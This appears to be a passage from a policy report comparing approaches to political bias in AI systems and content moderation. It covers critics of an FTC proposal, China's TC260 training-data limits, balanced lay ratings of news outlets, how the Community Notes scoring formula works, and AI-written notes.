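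They also argue that there is no neutral model for developers to return to. A newly trained model only continues text, so developers have to teach it to answer questions, which means choosing what counts as a good answer. A single fact in an answer can be right or wrong, but the groups argue that a model's overall behavior, like a search engine's ranking, cannot be "accurate".

Their other main worry is that future FTC commissioners could use the same power against a model's answers on climate science or vaccine safety. The objection should therefore matter even to people who trust the current commissioners.

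The ACLU relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court rejected the idea that a state could correct the balance of views on social media. The ACLU argues that requiring disclosure would not remove the problem, because the FTC would still judge whether companies had explained their editorial choices well enough. But it accepts regulation of AI in hiring, lending and housing, where it considers discrimination to be conduct rather than speech.

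The R Street Institute, which favors free markets, agrees with the FTC that a patchwork of state AI laws is a danger, and counts more than 1,800 pending AI-related laws across the country. But its comment (2026) warns that the proposal would open a "Pandora's Box" and urges the FTC to deal with state barriers to commerce without "algorithmic speech policing". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, shares the concern about state laws but wants the FTC to show restraint.

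In 2004, activists made a similar request, asking the FTC to investigate Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced". The chairman at the time declined because he saw no way to assess the slogan without assessing the news itself. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026) concludes more generally that the agency cannot police claims of objectivity without policing objectivity itself.

The critics are right about broad claims such as "accurate" or "truth-seeking", but claims about procedure are different. If a company states that it never adjusts rankings for politics, and its internal files show that it subtracts points from Republican outlets, the FTC could prove the statement false without deciding whether any outlet or answer was right. A final policy limited to such cases would answer much of the criticism. The proposal also treats general advertising as an implied promise of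 neutrality.

That inference needs better evidence. EFF and its partners point out that the FTC cites no survey of what users expect. The Forbes figure, even if correct, measures whether people check answers, not what they think the company has promised.

Some critics would require companies to publish facts instead of describing their own ideology. EFF and its partners suggest that a law requiring companies to publish system prompts might be constitutional, since the text already exists. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported at least some openness about prompts. The America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, would have Congress require companies to publish specifications without telling them where to set the "ideological dial". Either approach could help outsiders spot a rule like Grok's, but not preferences a model learned in training.

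### China's limit for a training source

Under regulations in force since August 2023, generative AI offered to the public in mainland China must uphold "core socialist values", an official ideology, and must not produce content that incites people to overthrow the state. The regulations also require developers to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex, age and other characteristics.

In February 2024, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, published detailed requirements as TC260-003. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025. This section uses the main numbers from the 2024 document, which the national standard appears to have kept.

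A developer must assess a source before collecting data from it, and must not collect from it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. After collection, the developer checks again and must not train on the source if the share is above 5%. Developers also may not use information that China blocks under its internet laws, whatever the percentage.

"Illegal or harmful" refers to the 11 kinds of illegal information and nine kinds of harmful information listed in an earlier regulation on online content. The illegal kinds include threats to national security, damage to the nation's honor and rumors that disturb public order. The harmful kinds include exaggerated headlines and gossip about scandals. A foreign newspaper could therefore exceed the limit by reporting critically on the Communist Party, and a celebrity website could exceed it by publishing clickbait.

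For checks on the finished training collection, the 2024 document uses a separate list of 31 risks:

| Category | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism or ethnic hatred |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, sex, age, occupation or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, revealing trade secrets |
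| Violations of people's rights | 7 | Invading privacy, damaging someone's reputation |
| Failure to meet the needs of a specialized service | 2 | Inaccurate or unreliable content, for example in medical information |

People must review at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the whole collection, and at least 96% of these must be free of all 31 risks. Developers must also check a random sample of at least 10% of the collection with keywords, classifiers or similar tools, and at least 98% of that sample must pass. For a collection as large as Meituan's 23.2 billion filtered documents, the automated check would cover at least 2.32 billion.

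### The threshold applied to 4,000 items

The minimum of 4,000 applies to the whole collection, but suppose a developer also checks 4,000 items from a single source. The developer can use the source if reviewers find no more than 200 illegal or harmful items, which is 5%, but has to reject the whole source if they find 201. If they found 240, or 6%, the developer would have to reject the source even though 94% of the items checked were acceptable.

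When a source is close to the 5% limit, chance can affect whether it passes. If 4.5% of a large source is illegal or harmful, a random sample of 4,000 items will contain 180 such items on average, but about 6% of the time it will contain more than 200 and the source will fail. If the true share is 5.5%, the sample will contain 200 or fewer about 9% of the time, and the source will pass. Smaller samples are less reliable. With only 100 items, a source with a true share of 3% would fail about 8% of the time.

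The review of the whole collection is slightly stricter, since at most 160 of 4,000 items (4%) can contain any of the 31 risks. If reviewers counted the same items under both lists, a developer could accept several sources in which 4.5% of items are forbidden and then find that the combined collection fails. The developer would have to remove individual items as well as whole sources, using the kinds of word lists and classifiers that shaped C4.

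The result can also depend on what counts as one source. A news site might have 1,000 pages about politics, 600 of them forbidden, and 9,000 allowed pages about other subjects. A developer that treated the site as one source would find that 6% of its pages were forbidden and reject all 10,000. If the developer treated each section as a separate source, it would reject the politics section, where 60% of the pages are forbidden, and could keep the other 9,000 pages. Either way, it would also reject the 400 political pages that broke no rule.

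Under the standard, developers must test a service with questions that it should answer, including some about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, and the service may refuse no more than 5% of them. A service therefore cannot pass by refusing every sensitive question, but its answers do not have to include views that the source rules have removed.

### Who checks, and what people can contest

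| | US purchasing order | FTC proposal | Chinese standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as bias | Partisan or ideological judgments that developers add intentionally and users neither request nor readily see | Undisclosed steering away from the accuracy users expect | Discrimination, which is banned along with content that violates official values |
| Who checks | The agency buying the model, mainly using the vendor's documents | The FTC, then a court if the company fights the case | The company or an assessor it hires, then the internet regulator |
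| Whom it binds | Companies that sell language models to federal agencies | Nobody directly, though the underlying law covers most commercial AI | Services open to the public in mainland China, in practice |
| What a company can do | Disclose its judgments, fix a breach or give up the contract | Disclose its aims or defend itself in court | Correct the fault and apply again |

The Chinese standard is formally voluntary, as the "T" in its number indicates. But services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before they launch. The standard describes what that assessment should cover. Companies that use a model only internally or for research do not have to register it.

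China's rule sets a numerical limit, so a developer knows that 201 forbidden items out of 4,000 are too many, whereas nobody can say how much steering the FTC would tolerate. But the count depends on labels such as "harming the national image", which are as open to interpretation as "ideological objectives". Since a company could lose its registration over a mistake, its reviewers have good reason to count doubtful items as forbidden.

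Conduct that satisfies one government could offend the other. A Chinese chatbot that follows its home country's rules has been steered toward political aims. If its maker advertised it to Americans as accurate without disclosing that steering, the FTC's theory would seem to apply. ICLE notes that DeepSeek's terms warn that answers may contain errors, but such a warning would not tell users about political requirements.

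American companies can challenge the FTC before independent judges, and groups such as EFF and the ACLU can publicly oppose a proposal before it takes effect. Chinese companies can comment on draft standards and correct a rejected application, but they have little chance of contesting the political categories. Users in China can complain to the provider or the authorities about an answer but cannot see which sources the developer rejected.

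American users usually can't see that either. Neither country requires an AI developer to notify a newspaper, website or blogger before excluding their work from training or search, so the people who wrote it may never learn there was a decision to contest.

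## Ratings by politically mixed groups of ordinary people

Under the American and Chinese rules, officials, courts or companies decide what counts as bias. Ordinary people could decide instead, provided that one political side can't outvote the other. Researchers have tried this with news outlets, and X has tried it with corrections to individual posts.

### Trust in 60 news outlets

In *Fighting misinformation*, Pennycook and Rand (2019) ran two surveys in the United States, with 1,010 and 970 participants. People rated how familiar they were with 60 news outlets and how much they trusted them. The outlets included mainstream ones, "hyperpartisan" sites such as Breitbart and Daily Kos, and sites that published blatantly false stories. The researchers gave Democrats and Republicans equal weight in the final ratings.

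MIT News' *Want to squelch fake news?* reports the average trust in one of the surveys on a scale from 1 to 5. The last column is the average of the two parties:

| Outlets | Democrats | Republicans | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream outlets | 2.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Fox News | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Hyperpartisan sites | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| False-news sites | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

The parties disagreed about mainstream outlets but distrusted hyperpartisan and false-news sites to about the same degree. With the parties' ratings weighted equally, every mainstream outlet except one scored above every hyperpartisan or false-news site. Fox News, which Wikipedia's editors now consider generally unreliable on politics, scored above the mainstream average.

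The balanced ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers. According to Nieman Lab, this was largely because both groups gave very low ratings to the hyperpartisan and false-news sites. They agreed much less about mainstream outlets. If two groups both rated 40 bad sites at 1 and rated 20 better outlets independently and at random between 3 and 5, their ratings would have a correlation of about 0.95, although they would agree only by chance about which of the 20 was best. Balanced ratings are therefore good for identifying the worst sites, which is the use Rand recommends, but much less useful for choosing between CNN and Fox News.

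People also tend to distrust outlets they don't know. This lowers the ratings of false-news sites, which are known mostly to people who like them. In 2018, Facebook planned to count only ratings from people familiar with an outlet, but Pennycook and Rand found that this made the ratings much less accurate. If everyone's ratings count, though, a careful town newspaper that few people have heard of could score as badly as a fake one. The researchers suggest showing people sample articles before they rate an outlet.

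How closely lay ratings match expert ratings also depends on which experts are used. In *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment*, about 15 lay ratings per article were enough to reach a correlation of 0.9 with journalists' ratings of 50 articles on climate and the environment, but only 0.7 with climate scientists' ratings. The journalists cared more about a publication's reputation, while the scientists cared more about the evidence in the article, which is harder for ordinary readers to judge.

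### Suspensions after the 2020 election

Balanced ratings can also help explain an unequal outcome because they show how often each political side links to unreliable sites and don't depend on fact-checkers' judgment. *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) summarizes a study that Mosleh and four colleagues published in *Nature*. They sampled 9,000 Twitter users who had posted about the 2020 presidential election. Half had shared a pro-Trump hashtag and half a pro-Biden one. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

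The researchers then checked which news sites these users had linked to in the month before the election. Eight fact-checkers and politically balanced groups of laypeople rated the sites. By either set of ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. Macpherson (2025) reports in *What Does Research Tell Us About Technology Platform “Censorship”?* that the gap remained even when only Republicans rated the sites, though she mistakenly says the study was about Facebook.

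A rule that ignores politics could produce such a gap in suspensions. Suppose each link to a low-quality site carries a 1% risk of suspension, and every Biden supporter shares 5 such links while every Trump supporter shares 20. About 4.9% of the Biden supporters and 18.2% of the Trump supporters would be suspended.

So a neutral rule could explain the gap in suspensions, but the study does not show that Twitter applied one. Twitter may have suspended people for other reasons, and it could have been stricter with one side for the same conduct. Mosleh and his colleagues argue only that the gap isn't evidence of bias, and they don't rule bias out. A direct test would compare Trump and Biden supporters who had broken the same rules equally often.

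The ratings cover whole sites rather than individual articles, and some small conservative sites may have scored badly partly because the raters didn't know them. The researchers found similar patterns in seven other datasets, which included data from 16 countries. Rand cautions, however, that the users they studied do not represent Americans in general.

### How Community Notes works

Community Notes, a feature of X, lets volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone if "enough contributors from different points of view" consider it helpful.

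Twitter began testing the system in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. An early version published a note if at least 84% of its ratings were helpful, which an organized group could exploit. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the method that replaced it. It predicts how each person will rate each note:

predicted rating = overall average + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

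The rater term is higher for people who call most notes helpful. The system estimates each viewpoint as a number from past ratings, without knowing anyone's party. In practice, left-leaning raters get negative numbers and right-leaning raters get positive ones (Li and Bakker, 2026, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*). If the rater and the note are on the same side, the product of their numbers is positive and the predicted rating rises. The system chooses the values that best fit all the ratings.

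Only the note term counts toward a note's score. The other terms account for approval that has little to do with the note's quality, such as approval from generous raters who like most notes and partisans who like notes from their own side. The note term measures the approval that remains. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), the system labels a note helpful if it scores 0.40 or more and not helpful if it scores −0.08 or less. Any other note is labeled "needs more ratings" and stays hidden. X also applies further checks before it publishes a note.

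Suppose two notes each get 20 ratings, 16 of them "helpful". For simplicity, the overall average and the rater term add up to 0.3 for every rater, and the viewpoint is −1 for left-leaning raters and 1 for right-leaning raters.

| | Note backed by both sides | Note backed only by the left |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from the left | 8 of 10 | 16 of 16 |
| "Helpful" ratings from the right | 8 of 10 | 0 of 4 |
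| Average approval | 80% | 80% |
| Note's viewpoint | 0 | −0.5 |
| Note term | 0.5 | 0.2 |

For the second note, the formula predicts 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for raters on the left and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for raters on the right, which matches how they voted. The note's viewpoint accounts for its popularity on the left, so its note term is only 0.2, which is too low for publication, while the first note's 0.5 is high enough.

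In this example, the note term is the average of the two sides' approval rates minus 0.3. The second note gets 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 even though four times as many people from the left rated it. The formula therefore works roughly like Pennycook and Rand's equal weighting of the parties. But it doesn't require a majority on each side. A note that everyone on the left likes could reach 0.40 with only 40% approval on the right.

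X publishes the code and the ratings, and *Request a Note* (2025) used them to reproduce the status of 99.7% of notes. Nobody outside OpenAI or Google can run a check like this on how their AI products rank sources.

One weakness of the formula is that it places everyone on a single scale. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X does this to avoid overfitting, or mistaking chance patterns in the data for real ones. But some disputes, perhaps including those about foreign wars, don't divide people along the usual left-right line. A note that only one side of such a dispute supports could appear to have broad support.

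### Whose posts get notes

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, used Community Notes to look for a partisan gap without rating outlets. They studied 218,382 English-language notes that volunteers proposed between January 2023 and June 2024. About 60% were on posts by Republicans. Raters found 10.4% of these notes helpful, compared with 6.8% of notes on Democrats' posts. As a result, Republicans wrote 2.3 times as many posts with helpful notes as Democrats did.

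Republicans didn't post more than Democrats in a random sample. The gap between the parties was wider among published notes than among proposed ones. If left-leaning volunteers had targeted Republicans, the need for support from both sides should have narrowed it.

This is better evidence than the suspension study in one respect, because people judged individual posts rather than whole sites. But the formula balances the opinions of people who volunteer to rate notes, and they may differ from the public. The random sample also counted posts rather than views. Volunteers are more likely to notice a false claim that millions of people see, and the sample doesn't show which party wrote more of the most popular posts.

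### Few notes appear, and many appear late

*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that X publishes only about 9% of proposed notes, an average of 26 hours after the post. Meta, which introduced a similar system in 2025, publishes 6%. Earlier studies that the paper cites found that about 80% of a post's engagement had happened by the time a note appeared. Published notes do seem useful. In other research it cites, they reduced resharing of misleading posts by 45% to 62%, and medical professionals judged 98% of notes on Covid vaccines accurate.

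The delay is partly deliberate. X's formula treats every note as if it started with about nine neutral ratings, which makes it harder for a few friends to get a note published. For a note with *k* ratings, this penalty multiplies the note term by about *k* / (*k* + 9). The note that both sides backed would score about 0.34 instead of 0.5 with 20 ratings, and would need 36 similar ratings to reach 0.40. A "helpful" rating from a very generous rater can lower the score of a note near the threshold, because it adds to the count but provides little new support.

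Many notes never get enough ratings. Laprevotte found 178,783 that would pass this threshold if they kept getting ratings like the ones they already had. Of those at least 180 days old, 44% received no ratings from eligible raters after the first day. In late 2025, X added a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings.

Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when its support is at least as strong, on each of eight measures, as the support for several notes that X has already published. In a test on 857,256 past notes, this rule would have published 35,945 that X did not. Raters considered these about as helpful as the notes that only X's method published. The rule would have published the notes that both methods chose a median of 0.9 hours sooner, which is a small gain compared with a 26-hour delay.

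More speed would not help where the two sides disagree. In Renault and colleagues' data, raters found only 13 of the 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts helpful. Many of the others were probably partisan complaints, but the system can't distinguish them from accurate notes that half the raters reject. Both sides could accept a note correcting the number of votes for a bus fare rise, but probably not one about whether the town needed the rise. Simulations that Laprevotte cites also suggest that 5% to 20% of raters, if organized, could keep a helpful note hidden.

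These weaknesses matter most in a crisis. VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation* describes research by the British think tank Demos, which found that notes were largely invisible to users during the 2024 riots in the United Kingdom. In March 2026, *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, from Meta's semi-independent Oversight Board, warned about expanding notes to countries with repressive governments or ongoing conflicts, and to some countries holding elections. The board advised Meta to withhold the feature from highly polarized countries, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US poses 'significant' risks*.

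EFCSN (2026), a network of European fact-checkers, wants Meta to use notes alongside professional fact-checkers, not in place of them. Its members have a financial interest in this, as fact-checkers can be paid for the work. Nieman Lab reported that Facebook paid the French newspaper *Libération* $245,000 for fact-checking in 2018. But the evidence on delay and disagreement supports the network's argument.

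### AI now writes half of the published notes

Since September 2025, developers have been able to run AI systems that propose notes on X. Only people can rate the notes, as *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had recommended. The largest AI writer, which belongs to the team that runs Community Notes, wrote 41% of the notes proposed in June 2026 and 52% of the notes X showed, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). The paper also reports that the daily number of published notes, from people and AI together, rose by 86% in about a year.

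This writer uses two versions of Grok. The company trained one of them on Community Notes data to research and write notes that people will find helpful. Other models discard drafts that raters would probably reject, and another model can delete a proposed note after as few as three ratings. This saves volunteers' time, and the AI writer used only 22% of all ratings. But a system that learns from raters' approval may stop proposing accurate notes that one side dislikes. Miller and colleagues evaluate the notes mainly by their ratings, speed and reach.

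Human volunteers can still write notes on posts the AI writer skips. Among posts with a published note, 30% had no AI-written proposal. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes X's "collaborative notes", which an AI model drafts and then revises using people's ratings and suggestions.

Li and Bakker, who don't work for X, tested their own AI writer on the platform for three months. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. On the scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher, after adjustment for differences between raters and notes. Right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. X published 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human notes, partly because AI writers had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so their notes started later and got fewer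 ratings. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had slightly higher scores.

The specially trained version of Grok shows that politically mixed ratings can shape how an AI system researches a claim. An AI search engine could also rank pages using balanced ratings of outlets instead of NewsGuard's scores. If it multiplied each page's relevance by its outlet's average trust rating from Pennycook and Rand's survey, a page from a hyperpartisan site would have to be about 1.4 times as relevant as one from a mainstream site to rank equally.

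### Agreeing that a headline is false

Both parties can accept a label and still disagree about what a company should do with the content. For *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023) surveyed 1,120 American Democrats and Republicans. Each person saw two false headlines, one favoring their own party and one favoring the other. The researchers told them that fact-checkers had established that both were false.

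| Response to a false headline | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| The company should remove it | 69% | 34% |
| I would report it as harmful | 49% | 27% |
| Removing it would be censorship | 29% | 65% |

Some of this gap could come from disagreement about the facts, since people still rated about a fifth of the headlines as accurate. But among those who agreed a headline was inaccurate, Democrats were still nearly twice as likely as Republicans to want it removed. The gap also remained for eight headlines that both parties, on average, considered false. *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* describes another study in which partisan differences persisted among people with accurate beliefs.

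Democrats were also less willing to remove headlines that helped their own side (64%) than ones that helped Republicans (75%). Republicans were equally reluctant in both cases. Appel and colleagues suggest that the overall gap may come from different values or from what each party's leaders say about free speech. Brittany Solomon's finding that the parties largely agree about which hate speech to censor may therefore not apply to false claims.

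Community Notes avoids part of this dispute because it leaves the post up. An AI search engine can similarly choose between citing a doubtful source with a warning and leaving it out. Many Republicans who would accept the warning might consider leaving the source out censorship, although Appel and colleagues asked only about social media.

### Experts, algorithms and juries

People may also care who makes the decision. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed 93 American Facebook users four decisions to remove a post or leave it up. The researchers randomly paired posts and outcomes with four supposed decision-makers: a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts and a jury of Facebook users. Participants answered five questions about each decision, on matters such as trust, fairness and whether Facebook should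 keep using the process. The answers added up to a legitimacy score between 5 and 25.

The researchers had expected juries to do best because they are independent and democratic. Expert panels scored highest instead, about 1.8 points above algorithms and 1.7 above juries. The differences between the other deciders were too small to be conclusive. Participants also compared the four directly:

| Decider | Most trustworthy | Most impartial | Least impartial |
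|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 41% | 28% | 8% |
| Algorithm | 30% | 51% | 13% |
| Jury of users | 28% | 18% | 36% |
| Paid contractor | 14% | 9% | 46% |

About half the participants considered the algorithm the most impartial, but more people trusted the experts. A company that presents its source rankings as the work of an algorithm may therefore seem neutral without being trusted. The low score for juries is discouraging for ratings by ordinary people, but the sample was small and the descriptions were short. People might think better of a panel if they knew it gave both parties equal weight, or if it explained its decisions. Laprevotte cites research in which people trusted community notes more than simple misinformation warnings, largely because the notes explained what was wrong with the post.

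Agreement with the decision mattered more than who had made it. Each additional point of agreement on the researchers' scale raised the legitimacy score by 1.87, slightly more than replacing an algorithm with an expert panel. The researchers had looked for posts that divided opinion fairly evenly, so almost any decision would have displeased many people.
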